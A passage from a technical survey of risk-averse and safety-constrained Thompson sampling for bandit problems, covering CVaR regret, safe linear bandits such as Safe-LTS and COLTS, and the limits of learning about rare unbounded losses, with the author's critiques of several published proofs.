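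Another problem is that the paper's theorems allow an arm's variance to exceed 1, but CVaR-TS still draws each mean with variance 1/n_i, which is then too small. For an arm with variance 4 and α close to 1, the paper's lower bound on regret is about four times its upper bound, so the two can't both be true.

In simulations by Chang and colleagues, with 15 arms and 1,000 rounds, CVaR-TS had lower regret than two confidence-bound algorithms, RC-LCB and MARAB. The largest difference was in how often the algorithms reported a feasible arm. With a threshold of 2, RC-LCB did so in every run, MARAB in at least 99%, and CVaR-TS in 2% to 3%. By the standard definition of CVaR, every arm has a CVaR below 1.9, so all 15 were feasible and the reports from RC-LCB and MARAB were correct, although Chang and colleagues count them as errors.

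Even the correct Gaussian formula is inaccurate for the risky arm. Given the arm's true mean and variance, it puts the 5% CVaR at −5.7 instead of −1.02, and the 0.1% CVaR at −9.9 instead of −100. Chang and colleagues suggest extending their method to entropic risk, which for a Gaussian reward equals −μ + γσ²/2. With γ = 0.05, this formula gives the risky arm a risk of −0.64, lower than the safe arm's −0.5, so the risky arm looks better even though its true entropic risk is 1.88.

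### CVaR for bounded rewards

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, give two algorithms that calculate CVaR from whole distributions instead of from a mean and a variance. They define CVaR regret as the expected number of pulls of each arm multiplied by the gap between its CVaR and the best arm's, summed over the arms.

M-CVTS requires a list of the rewards each arm can give. It starts with a uniform prior over their probabilities, draws a set of probabilities from the posterior, and calculates the CVaR of the resulting distribution. B-CVTS needs only each arm's largest possible reward, which it adds to the observed rewards as an artificial observation. It then reweights them as non-parametric Thompson sampling does, but calculates their CVaR instead of their average. Like that method, B-CVTS is not strictly posterior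 sampling.

Both algorithms are asymptotically optimal. Here KL_inf is defined as before, but with CVaR in place of the mean. The expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

ln T / KL_inf + o(ln T),

which matches the lower bound that Baudry and colleagues prove for CVaR. The theorem for M-CVTS covers rewards with a known finite list of values, and the theorem for B-CVTS covers continuous bounded rewards with a known maximum.

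The risky arm takes only two values, so the theorem for M-CVTS applies to it. Its 5% CVaR would equal the safe arm's 0.5 if the loss probability were about 0.00025 instead of 0.001. The divergence between these two cases is about 0.00064, so the leading term for the number of risky-arm pulls is about 1,550 ln T.

Earlier confidence-bound algorithms for CVaR, such as U-UCB and CVaR-UCB, have regret bounds of order K ln T/(α²Δ) for rewards scaled to [0, 1], where Δ is the smallest CVaR gap. For the risky arm, this allows roughly 1.8 million ln T pulls, ignoring constants. The actual number may be far lower, but the bound can grow quickly when α is small and the largest loss is far from typical rewards.

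Baudry and colleagues tested their algorithms on the task of recommending planting dates for maize. Yields vary with the weather, and a farmer may care more about avoiding a very poor harvest than about the average. Experts can estimate the natural limits on yields, but the distribution may have several peaks, so standard parametric models fit poorly. With rewards from the DSSAT crop simulator, both Thompson samplers outperformed U-UCB and CVaR-UCB, whose confidence bounds were wider than necessary. CVaR-UCB generally did better than U-UCB.

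M-CVTS and B-CVTS are both asymptotically optimal but behave very differently at the start. If the learner knows the safe arm's reward, M-CVTS first pulls the risky arm after about 4,000 rounds on average, because it gives that arm's loss probability a uniform prior. B-CVTS, like non-parametric Thompson sampling, pulls the risky arm in every round until the first loss. If that loss comes on the 1,000th pull, B-CVTS still pulls the arm in the next round with probability 0.22.

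### What a CVaR regret bound allows

In a million rounds, the leading term for the risky arm is about 21,400 pulls, which produce about 21 losses of 100 on average. A learner with the best possible CVaR regret thus avoids the risky arm in about 98% of rounds but still repeatedly incurs the loss it was meant to avoid. For runs shorter than about 15,000 rounds, the leading term exceeds the number of rounds, so it gives no useful limit.

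CVaR regret, like ordinary regret, is computed from the arms the learner pulls, not from the rewards it receives. Each pull of the risky arm adds 1.52, the gap between the two arms' CVaRs, whether the reward is 1 or −100.

The bound limits the chance of a bad run only through Markov's inequality. In 5% of sufficiently long runs of B-CVTS, for example, the learner pulls the risky arm about 3,000 times or more before its first loss. Choosing a risk-averse criterion doesn't guarantee a lighter regret tail, which would need a separate proof.

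CVaR regret is also based on the reward from a single round, so it can favour a different arm from the one whose total reward has the better CVaR. Over 1,000 pulls, the risky arm's total reward averages about 650 in the worst 5% of runs, while the safe arm's total is always 500. An investor who only cares about the total at the end of the year might prefer the risky arm, even with a 5% CVaR criterion. A doctor treating 1,000 patients can't offset one patient's death against the others' gains, so the single-round ranking makes more sense there.

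Zhu and Tan's definition of regret, by contrast, depends on the whole sequence of rewards. Baudry and colleagues consider such definitions harder to interpret and prefer to add up the gaps between the arms.

### Other continuous risk measures

*A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits* (Chang and Tan, 2021) extends both of these CVaR algorithms to other risk measures by replacing CVaR with the chosen measure. The extended versions are ρ-MTS, for rewards with a known finite list of values, and ρ-NPTS, for rewards in a known interval, where ρ stands for the risk measure, not for risk tolerance.

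The theory requires the risk measure to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the cumulative distribution function changes the measure only slightly. The mean, CVaR, mean-variance and entropic risk are all continuous when rewards are bounded. Value at risk is not, because it is a quantile, and a tiny change in probability can make a quantile jump from one reward to another.

The restriction to bounded rewards is essential because, without a limit on losses, two arms can have almost identical cumulative distribution functions and very different CVaRs. The risky arm's distribution function never differs by more than 0.001 from that of an arm that always pays 1, however large the rare loss is. But if the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the risky arm's 5% CVaR falls from −1.02 to about −20,000.

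Chang and Tan also require a condition called dominance, which ensures that the learner draws optimistically often enough to return to a good arm after a bad start. The condition concerns the distribution closest to an arm's record that would bring the arm's risk measure up to the target. It requires that the possible rewards can be divided into two groups so that moving some of this distribution's probability from the first group to the second never makes the measure worse. For CVaR, the second group can be the highest reward alone.

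Under these conditions, ρ-MTS matches the lower bound for CVaR, and for other measures that reweight outcomes by rank, with any finite list of rewards. For mean-variance and entropic risk, Chang and Tan prove optimality only when rewards take two values. The risky and safe arms together have three possible rewards, −100, 0.5 and 1, so the theorem covers the choice between them under CVaR but not under entropic risk. For mean-variance with rewards of 0 or 1, the result replaces Zhu and Tan's looser constant with the best possible one.

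They could not prove that ρ-NPTS is optimal, so they tested it on three arms with Beta-distributed rewards. Over 5,000 rounds, its regret was close to the theoretical lower bound for two composite risk measures, one of which added mean-variance to CVaR. All rewards lay between 0 and 1, and none of the arms had rare large losses.

### The extension to sub-Gaussian rewards

Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, claims to close this gap and extend the result to unbounded rewards, using continuity alone. The first theorem covers ρ-NPTS for bounded rewards, and the second covers a modified algorithm for sub-Gaussian rewards, including Gaussian ones. Both require each reward distribution to have a bounded density, which rules out arms that give any exact reward with positive probability, such as the risky arm.

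To handle a growing number of observations, Chang groups nearby rewards into a fixed number of bins in the analysis. The total random weights of the bins again follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the analysis can work with a fixed number of values even though the algorithm uses every reward separately.

The theorem for sub-Gaussian rewards cannot be true as stated. Unbounded rewards have no maximum to use as the artificial reward, so the modified algorithm pulls each arm once and then puts random weights only on the observed rewards. Suppose the measure is the ordinary mean, and two Gaussian arms have variance 1 and means of 0.5 and 0. In about 7% of runs, the better arm's first reward is below −1. As long as that is the arm's only observed reward, every mean the algorithm samples for that arm equals it.

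The learner returns to the better arm only if the rival's draw is even lower than the better arm's. After 100 pulls of the rival, its draws center near 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so this practically never happens. The probability of such a low draw falls exponentially with the number of rival pulls, so with positive probability the learner never returns. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly. The same failure occurs with CVaR.

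For bounded rewards, the artificial reward prevents this failure under the usual risk measures, but the printed proof has a gap. Chang bounds the number of rounds in which the learner pulls an inferior arm while that arm's record is misleading. This works because each such pull adds to the record. Chang then applies the same argument to rounds in which the best arm's record is misleading, but that record doesn't change while the learner pulls other arms, so a bad start can last for a very large number of rounds. Controlling this delay is the difficult step in the earlier proofs and the purpose of Chang and Tan's dominance condition.

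The simulations used two arms, 10,000 rounds and 200 runs per test. On Beta rewards with a CVaR criterion, ρ-NPTS had regret close to the lower bound, while Risk-LCB, a confidence-bound algorithm, explored much more than necessary. In the one test with Gaussian arms, the modified algorithm's regret was also near the lower bound, but the criterion was the Sharpe ratio, not the mean or CVaR. An average over 200 runs on one problem can't establish a bound for every problem in the class.

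### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of an investment's return relative to its risk, and equals the mean divided by the standard deviation. Unlike mean-variance, it needs no parameter for risk tolerance. Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, study a modified version,

μ / (L₀ + ρσ²),

where L₀ is a small positive constant that keeps the ratio finite when the estimated variance is close to zero. They divide by the variance rather than the standard deviation, which can change the ranking. An arm with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a higher Sharpe ratio than one with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.7, at 1 against 0.86. With ρ = 1 and a negligible L₀, the modified ratio prefers the second arm, at 1.22 against 1. Chang uses the usual Sharpe ratio, so the two papers have different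 objectives, although Chang presents the newer theorem as including the older result.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, SRTS, assumes Gaussian rewards. It draws each arm's mean and precision from a normal-gamma posterior and pulls the arm with the highest resulting ratio. They claim regret of order log T and a lower bound of the same order, and report that SRTS outperformed existing risk-aware algorithms in synthetic tests. The theory requires L₀ to be smaller than every arm's variance, so it excludes arms with a constant reward, such as the safe arm.

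The proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated. The lemma bounds the variance of the number of times any policy pulls an arm by T/2. But a policy can toss a fair coin to choose between two arms and then pull the chosen arm in all T rounds. The number of pulls of each arm is then 0 or T with equal probability, so its variance is T²/4. A similar bound might hold for SRTS, but it would need its own proof.

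The regret decomposition that follows is also flawed as printed, because it adds a positive amount for every pull of the best arm whenever that arm's ratio is positive. A good algorithm pulls the best arm in almost every round, so the bound grows linearly with T even if the number of pulls of inferior arms grows only logarithmically. The claim of logarithmic regret therefore needs a corrected argument.

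### Heavy-tailed losses

These theorems all assume Gaussian, sub-Gaussian or bounded rewards, so none covers losses that follow a power law. Chang lists heavy tails as an open problem. Baudry and colleagues mention CVaR methods that need only weak moment conditions, but those are for pure exploration, where losses incurred before the final recommendation don't count.

A confidence-bound algorithm for CVaR regret could, in outline, use the robust averages that Robust UCB uses to estimate means. The CVaR formula contains the average of the shortfall max(x − X, 0), which the learner can estimate for a range of values of x with a truncated mean or a median of means. The learner then adds a margin for error. The designer would have to supply a moment bound, as with Robust UCB.

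The formula divides the average shortfall by α, so it also multiplies any error by 1/α. With a finite moment of order 1+ε, this simple approach needs up to (1/α)^((1+ε)/ε) times as many pulls as a comparison of means with the same gap. At the 5% level, that factor is 400 when the variance is finite (ε = 1) and 8,000 when ε = 0.5. The bounds for U-UCB and CVaR-UCB with bounded rewards also contain a factor of 1/α², so the increase from 400 to 8,000 comes from the heavier tail.

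Truncation is also more dangerous under this criterion. If the threshold is too low to include the risky arm's shortfall of 101, the estimated 5% CVaR is 1 instead of −1.02. Discarding the same loss raises the estimated mean by only 0.1. The margin has to cover this larger bias, which is why the learner needs so many more pulls.

Rare large gains affect CVaR less than they affect the mean. To prove that logarithmic regret is impossible without a known bound, Ashutosh and colleagues gave an inferior arm a tiny chance of an enormous gain, which made its mean the highest. A one-in-a-million gain of any size hardly changes the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, so their proof does not carry over to CVaR.

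## Thompson sampling with a safety constraint in every round

A learner with the best possible CVaR regret still pulls a risky arm thousands of times, because a bound on total regret allows individual bad choices. A per-round constraint requires the expected cost of every action the learner takes to be within a limit, even in the first rounds, when it knows almost nothing about costs.

### Linear bandits with an unknown constraint

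Most of this research uses linear bandits. An action is a vector x of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. The expected reward is x·θ* and the expected cost is x·μ*, where the learner knows neither θ* nor μ*. After each round it observes the reward and the cost, both with noise. The constraint is

x_t·μ* ≤ C in every round t,

where the learner knows the limit C. Regret compares the learner's actions with the best action that satisfies the constraint.

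A limit on average risk would be much weaker than a limit in every round. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give the example of a harmless arm with reward 0.5 and a dangerous one with reward 1 and risk 1. If average risk is limited to 0.1, the best plan uses the dangerous arm in a tenth of rounds. In a clinical trial, a tenth of the patients would get the harmful drug. A per-round limit of 0.1 excludes the dangerous arm.

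Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish two guarantees.

- **Hard enforcement:** with high probability, no action in the whole run exceeds the limit.
- **Soft enforcement:** with high probability, the total excess Σ max(x_t·μ* − C, 0) grows more slowly than T.

Under soft enforcement, a cautious action cannot cancel an earlier violation, because negative terms count as zero. But the total does not show how the violations are spread. An excess of 1,000 over a million rounds could come from 1,000 violations of size 1 or from a violation of 0.001 in every round.

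Enforcing the limit in every round requires an action already known to be safe, since otherwise the first choice could break the limit. In the drug example, this action can be a dose of zero.

### Safe Linear Thompson Sampling

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give Safe-LTS, a Thompson sampling algorithm with a hard guarantee. They assume that the action set is convex and contains the zero vector, which is safe because C is positive. They also assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known variance factor R², that θ* and μ* have length at most S, and that every action has length at most L.

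Let V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, where λ is a positive constant and the sum runs over past actions x_s. This matrix records how much the learner has explored each direction. Each round has five steps.

1. Estimate θ* and μ* by regularised least squares. Call the estimates θ̂ and μ̂.
2. Build a confidence region for μ* from all vectors v for which √((v − μ̂)ᵀV(v − μ̂)) ≤ β, where β = R√(d ln((1 + (t−1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ.
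3. Permit only actions that satisfy x·v ≤ C for every v in the region.
4. Draw a reward vector θ̃ = θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)η, where η is random noise.
5. Take the permitted action with the highest x·θ̃, and observe its reward and cost.

Step 3 involves infinitely many vectors v but reduces to one inequality,

x·μ̂ + β‖x‖ ≤ C, where ‖x‖ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The norm ‖x‖ is large when the learner has explored little in the direction of x. For a single drug, the largest permitted dose is C/(μ̂ + β/√V) if this is positive and within the allowed range. With R = S = L = λ = 1, C = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this limit starts at 0.16. It rises as V grows, unless the observed costs raise μ̂.

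The safety proof uses only steps 2 and 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the region contains μ* in every round, and then every permitted action satisfies the constraint. This holds however the learner chooses its actions, as long as it bases them only on past data and independent randomness. Posterior sampling therefore affects the regret but not the safety guarantee, which would also hold for a learner that picked permitted actions at random or always took the one with the lowest reward.

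### Why Safe-LTS needs wider draws

The permitted set makes low regret harder to achieve. The regret proof needs at least a fixed fraction p of rounds to be optimistic, meaning that the drawn reward of the chosen action is at least the true reward of the best safe action, x*. Without a constraint, x* is always available, so a round is optimistic whenever the drawn reward of x* is at least its true reward. In the early rounds of Safe-LTS, however, x* may lie outside the permitted set.

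Moradipari and colleagues solve this with a scaled-down copy of x*. When the confidence region contains μ*, the permitted set contains ax*, where

a = 1 / (1 + (2β/C)‖x*‖).

If a is 0.25, for instance, the draw must rate x* at four times its true reward before the smaller action looks as good as x* really is. The proof therefore requires noise η that satisfies

P(u·η ≥ 1 + 2LS/C) ≥ p

for every direction u of length 1. The unconstrained algorithm needs only a 1 on the right of the inequality. The extra term is large when the limit C is small compared with LS, the largest expected cost that the assumptions allow.

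Moradipari and colleagues suggest Gaussian noise with variance 1 + 2LS/C. This meets the condition, but p falls quickly as the limit tightens. If LS/C is 10, p is about two in a million, and the regret bound contains the factor 4/p. Setting the standard deviation, rather than the variance, to 1 + 2LS/C keeps p at 0.16.

With fixed constants, the regret is, with high probability, of order d^(3/2) √(log d) · √T · (log T)^(3/2), the same order as for linear Thompson sampling without a constraint. In simulations with four-dimensional actions and 10,000 rounds, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as a Thompson sampler given the true safe set.

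Wide draws matter less once the permitted set is close to the true safe set. The paper also tests a version whose noise shrinks linearly to zero over the run. It had lower regret, but no proof covers it.

### Comparison with safe UCB

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents an earlier algorithm, Safe-LUCB, which builds the same kind of permitted set but uses UCB instead of random draws. Safe-LUCB first plays random actions from a small set that is safe for every μ* the paper's assumptions allow. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, if the best safe action stays below the limit by a known amount. If that action lies exactly on the limit, the bound rises to T^(2/3).

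Safe-LTS achieves √T regret in both cases and needs no initial phase. It has this advantage partly because its learner observes the cost of each action, whereas Safe-LUCB's learner observes only the losses. In Safe-LUCB's setting, the same unknown vector determines both losses and costs.

Later UCB algorithms have better regret bounds than Safe-LTS. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) lists several with regret of order d√T, a factor of √d lower, and adds one called ROFUL. ROFUL chooses a direction using optimistic estimates of both the reward and the constraint, then shortens the action until it is safe under the pessimistic estimate of the constraint. Its safety again comes from the confidence region.

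The bounds of order d√T rely on an exact UCB step, which is NP-hard in general, so no known method computes it quickly on every problem as the dimension grows. The fast approximations that Gangrade and Saligrama list have bounds that are worse by a factor of √d, as does Thompson sampling.

Simulations are also inconclusive about whether Safe-LTS or UCB performs better. A plain UCB rule restricted to the permitted set generally did worse than Safe-LTS, because it did not explore enough to enlarge the set. When Moradipari and colleagues widened its confidence region by the factor 1 + 2LS/C, UCB beat Safe-LTS on many problems but did badly on at least one.

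### Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling

Safe-LTS randomises only the reward estimate. The algorithms in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (COLTS) allow m constraints at once and also randomise the cost estimates, mainly to save computing time. Safe-LTS checks each constraint against a whole confidence region, which produces a curved boundary. A single draw of the cost vectors produces flat boundaries, which make the optimisation much faster.

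For each perturbation, COLTS draws one random vector ζ. It adds ωV^(−1/2)ζ to the reward estimate and subtracts the same term from the estimate of every cost, where ω plays the role of β. A draw that raises an action's estimated reward therefore lowers each of its estimated costs by the same amount.

With separate noise for each estimate, the best safe action would rarely look good in every estimate at once. Suppose there are ten estimates, one for reward and nine for costs, and each needs a favourable Gaussian draw of at least one standard deviation. Ten independent draws all succeed with probability 0.16^10, or about one in 100 million. With shared noise, one favourable draw is enough, which has probability 0.16. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of shared noise, because other useful actions may look good when the best one does not. Gangrade and Saligrama find that the rate of useful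 choices under independent noise falls as constraints are added, but more slowly than this calculation suggests.

If rewards and costs have independent noise and independent priors, exact posterior draws for the two are also independent, so drawing them with shared noise is not strictly posterior sampling.

The action that looks best under a draw may be unsafe, and sometimes no action satisfies the drawn constraints. Gangrade and Saligrama handle these problems in three ways.

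S-COLTS starts by repeating a known safe action until it has a reliable estimate of the safety margin Γ, the distance between that action's cost and the limit. In later rounds, it finds the best action under the draw and moves it towards the safe action until the resulting action passes the confidence-region test used in Safe-LTS. This test provides the hard guarantee, whatever noise the designer chooses.

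**E-COLTS** assumes that some action satisfies every constraint by some margin, but the learner need not know which one. It plays a fixed set of exploratory actions for on the order of √T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so that the drawn constraints can be satisfied later. In the other rounds, it takes the action that looks best under the draw, without a safety check.

**R-COLTS** assumes only that a safe action exists. In round t, it draws on the order of log t perturbations, solves the problem for each one, and takes the action with the highest apparent reward. With this many draws, at least one is almost certainly optimistic.

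The table compares these algorithms, leaving out logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. It includes DOSS, an earlier UCB algorithm for soft enforcement. For the known safe action, κ = 1 + Δ/Γ, where Δ is how much lower its reward is than that of the best safe action.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Regret | Total violation | Main computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safe UCB | Known safe action | κd√T | 0 | NP-hard |
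| Safe-LTS | Known safe action | κd^(3/2)√T | 0 | One problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | Known safe action | κd^(3/2)√T | 0 | One problem with linear constraints |
| DOSS | A safe action exists | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| E-COLTS | One action has a safety margin | κ′d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | One problem with linear constraints |
| R-COLTS | A safe action exists | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | About log t problems with linear constraints |

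The factor κ reflects the extra regret from never violating the constraint. If the known safe action earns 1 less than the best one and satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.1, κ is 11. The regret bound for E-COLTS uses κ′, the smallest such factor over all actions with a margin, so the algorithm benefits from a good safe action without having to identify it. But its bound also has a term proportional to 1/Γ⁴, which is 10,000 for a margin of 0.1.

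Gangrade and Saligrama tested the algorithms on a problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints. A hundred runs of 50,000 rounds took S-COLTS 18.7 minutes and Safe-LTS 96.7 minutes, and S-COLTS had slightly lower regret. Neither violated a constraint in any run, although the settings allowed a 10% chance of failure. The standard relaxation of DOSS would have to solve about 3.6 trillion optimisation problems in every round.

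These runs used narrower draws than the theorems require, with ζ of length 0.5 instead of about 5.2. Narrower draws don't affect the safety of S-COLTS, but the proved regret bounds no longer apply.

### Staying close to a baseline

Sometimes the designer has no separate cost to limit but has a treatment or policy that already works. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require the expected reward in each round to be at least b, with a chosen high probability. The learner knows a baseline arm whose expected reward is at least b₀ > b, so it may give up b₀ − b in expected reward each round to explore.

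Their algorithm, SEGE, mixes the baseline with a random exploratory action in proportions that keep the reward above b. As its estimates improve, it can replace the baseline in these mixtures with better arms. It takes the action that looks best only if a lower confidence bound on that action's reward is above b. The expected regret is of order √T log T. SEGE does not use Thompson sampling, but a Thompson sampler could choose among the actions that pass the same test and have the same safety guarantee, though a bound on its regret would need a separate proof.

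Research on "conservative bandits" uses a looser constraint, on the total reward so far. At every time t, the sum of expected rewards must be at least (1 − α)b₀t for some tolerance α, so good rounds can make up for a later bad one. Suppose b₀ = 1 and α = 0.1. After 100 rounds on a baseline that earns exactly 1 per round, the learner may take an action with an expected reward of −9, because the total of 91 still exceeds the required 90.9. Khezeli and Bitar's per-round constraint does not allow this. If b = (1 − α)b₀ and the failure probabilities over the rounds are small enough, their constraint implies the conservative one.

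### Safe bandits with separate arms

Safe-LTS, S-COLTS and SEGE all rely on mixing or scaling actions, which is impossible when the learner must choose one of K separate arms. Chen and colleagues therefore let the learner try unsafe arms and limit how often it does so. Each arm k has a mean reward μ_k and a mean risk ν_k, and individual rewards and risks lie between 0 and 1. Playing any arm other than the best safe one adds

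max(μ* − μ_k, ν_k − α)

to the regret, where α is the risk limit and μ* is the best safe arm's mean reward. An unsafe arm thus gets no credit for a high reward.

The algorithms of Chen and colleagues are optimistic about safety, whereas Safe-LTS is pessimistic. They compute a low but plausible value for each arm's risk, keep the arms where this value is within the limit, and choose the one with the highest reward index. Chen and colleagues analyse a version with confidence bounds for both reward and risk, a version with Thompson sampling for the reward, and a fully Bayesian version that takes the low risk value from a posterior quantile. In all three, the regret and the number of unsafe plays grow only logarithmically. The versions with Thompson sampling tended to have lower average regret in simulations.

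For the version with confidence bounds, the expected number of plays of an unsafe arm k is at most about

ln T / max(d₁, d₂).

Here d₂ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coin flips with success probabilities ν_k and α. The term d₁ is the same divergence for μ_k and μ* if μ_k is below μ*, and zero otherwise. Suppose the limit α is 0.1 and the unsafe arm has the higher reward, so d₁ is zero. Over a million rounds, the leading term is 6 plays if the arm's risk is 1, but about 1,130 if its risk is 0.15.

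Chen and colleagues also argue, according to Gangrade and Saligrama, that ordinary Thompson sampling with a single draw per arm cannot achieve sublinear regret in this problem. If the best arm's risk equals the limit α, the posterior for that risk narrows around α, but about half of the draws still fall above α, however much data the learner has. The learner then rejects the best arm in about half of all rounds, so its regret grows linearly. Using a low posterior quantile avoids this because it gives an optimistic estimate of the arm's risk.

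### A rare large cost

All of these constraints apply to the expected cost or reward. To see what this means for rare disasters, suppose a learner chooses a dose x of a drug, between 0 and 1. The cost is 0 with probability 0.999 and 1,000x with probability 0.001, so the expected cost is x. If the limit on expected cost is 0.5, every dose up to 0.5 counts as safe.

At the largest safe dose, one round in a thousand has a cost of 500, which is a thousand times the limit. A learner that chooses this dose for 1,000 rounds has a 63% chance of incurring at least one such cost, even though it never violates the constraint. Hard enforcement limits the expected cost of every action but not the cost that occurs.

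The confidence region can also fail. Suppose the designer runs Safe-LTS with the earlier settings, including R = 1, because early trials showed no costs. Assume the learner knows that a larger dose gives a larger reward, so it always takes the largest permitted dose.

The first dose is 0.16. As long as no loss occurs, μ̂ stays at zero and the confidence region shrinks around it, so the permitted dose rises. It passes the safe dose of 0.5 around round 180 and reaches 1 around round 280. The chance of no loss in the first 179 rounds is 84%, so the chance of a violation is at least 84%, although the designer set it at 1%.

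The first loss then makes the learner too cautious. If it comes in round 300, μ̂ jumps from 0 to about 11 and the permitted dose falls to about 0.045. Small doses add little to V, so the estimate recovers slowly. The dose stays below half of the true safe limit for roughly 50,000 rounds.

Because the noise is bounded, the theorem holds for a large enough R. The smallest valid value is about 269. With that value, the first dose is below 0.001, and the learner needs on the order of 100 million rounds to reach half of the largest safe dose. If costs followed a power law, no finite R would be valid. In that case, if a moment bound is known, a designer could build the region from a robust estimator such as a truncated mean.

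S-COLTS has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of confidence-region test. The algorithms for separate arms need only the largest possible cost, which sets the scale for the risk. If one arm always gives the full dose and has the higher reward, dividing its costs by 1,000 gives a risk of 0.001 and a limit of 0.0005. The leading term is then about 5,200 ln T unsafe plays, as in the earlier comparison between the risky arm and a safe arm at 0.5.

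### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

In August 2026, Dragazis and Pacchiano, in *Safety by Design*, replaced the limit on expected cost with a limit on realised cost. In each round, the cost C_t must satisfy

P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the limit. They study doses between 0 and 1 for patients with known features X. A known increasing function g of the dose multiplies the expected reward, the expected cost and the noise. A larger dose therefore makes the cost more variable as well as higher on average. If the cost noise is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s², a dose a meets the requirement when

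g(a)(X·μ* + s√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The second term in the brackets allows for bad luck, which an expected-cost constraint does not. The learner replaces X·μ* with the highest value in a confidence region, so it needs a correct s for both parts of the calculation. It needs no separate known safe action, because a dose of zero has zero cost in this model.

The algorithm is a form of UCB, not Thompson sampling. Its regret bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on δ because the benchmark must meet the same realised-cost requirement. In experiments with ten different limits, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a baseline that constrained only the expected cost.

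The new requirement limits how often a high cost occurs, but not how high it is. In the single-drug example, the full dose costs 1,000 with probability 0.001, so it satisfies P(C_t ≤ 0.5) ≥ 0.99 even though it violates the expected-cost constraint. The requirement also applies to each round separately, so δ = 0.01 allows about 10,000 breaches in a million rounds.

The sufficient condition can be much stricter than the requirement itself. With s = 269, δ = 0.01 and g(a) = a, the condition allows doses only up to about 0.0006, at which the largest possible cost is 0.61. If the designer sets s = 1, the condition allows a dose of 0.12 even when the learner knows the true mean. That dose produces a cost of about 120 once in a thousand rounds.

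Modelling the noise as proportional to the dose speeds up learning. Dragazis and Pacchiano divide each observed cost by g(a), so a tiny dose provides as much information as a large one. In the single-drug example with an expected-cost limit, the same change to Safe-LTS would cut the wait from around 100 million rounds to about 1.4 million.

They list Bayesian methods for realised-cost constraints as an open problem. A Thompson sampler could draw a reward vector and take the largest permitted dose if the drawn reward is positive, and no dose otherwise. This sampler would keep the safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends only on the permitted set, but its regret bound would need a new proof.

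## Losses with no known bound: why exploration needs outside knowledge

Safe-LTS requires the scale of the cost noise as an input, and the safe algorithms for separate arms require the largest possible cost. If the designer knows neither number, no algorithm can show that an arm is safe by trying it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an arm causes a loss with probability 1/n on each pull. The chance of seeing no loss in n pulls is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for any large n. Even after a million pulls without a loss, a learner therefore can't rule out a loss probability of one in a million.

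If a loss of size M has probability 1/n, it adds M/n to the expected loss of each pull. A record with no such losses contains no information about M, so it puts no upper limit on this expected loss. For example, a loss of a trillion with a probability of one in a million adds a million per pull. This applies to the first pull as well as later ones.

When M is known, the learner can calculate how many clean pulls it needs. After n clean pulls, the 95% upper limit on the loss probability is the value p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. To show that a possible loss of 1,000 lowers the average reward by less than 0.5 per pull, this limit must fall below 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 clean pulls. For a possible loss of 1,000,000, it takes about 6 million.

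The risky arm, which pays 1 or −1,000, has to pass the same test to beat a rival at 0.5. By contrast, Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1 favours the risky arm after a single pull that pays 1.

The test also does harm, because an arm fails it by causing the loss the learner wanted to avoid. This happens 95% of the time for an arm with a loss probability of exactly 0.0005.

### What kinds of knowledge help

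The argument assumes that the learner has no prior beliefs about losses. With a prior, the expected harm of a pull can be a definite number. If 10% of arms lose 1,000 with probability 0.001, as in an earlier example, the expected loss on the first pull is 0.1. But the prior must give the size of the loss a finite mean. If that mean is infinite and the size is independent of the probability, pulls without a loss make a future loss less likely but leave the expected harm infinite.

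It also assumes that losses have no limit. A known limit would cap the harm of each pull and make the test above finite. For regret, a limit on the mean is enough, and a moment bound like Robust UCB's provides one. Each pull of a bad arm then adds a limited amount to the regret, even though the loss itself can be arbitrarily large.

A learner with a known safe action never has to try any other arm, but the safe action alone gives it no information about the others. To learn about an arm without pulling it, the learner needs another source of information, such as similar situations, a simulator or a mentor.

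*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments and a learner that has no outside knowledge. In the first environment, action A pays 1 in every round, while action B leads permanently to a state that pays 0. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The learner has no data before its first choice, so every algorithm has at least an even chance of choosing the fatal action in one of the environments, and its expected regret there grows linearly.

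### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, combine a safe action with information from similar situations. In each round, the learner sees an input x, which consists of d numbers that describe the situation. It then either commits, which means following an existing policy, or abstains and receives exactly 0. The expected reward for committing, r(x), is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that:

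- r(0) is positive, where the origin stands for the situations the policy was built for;
- r changes by at most L per unit of distance;
- the inputs are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution;
- the noise in the rewards is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ².

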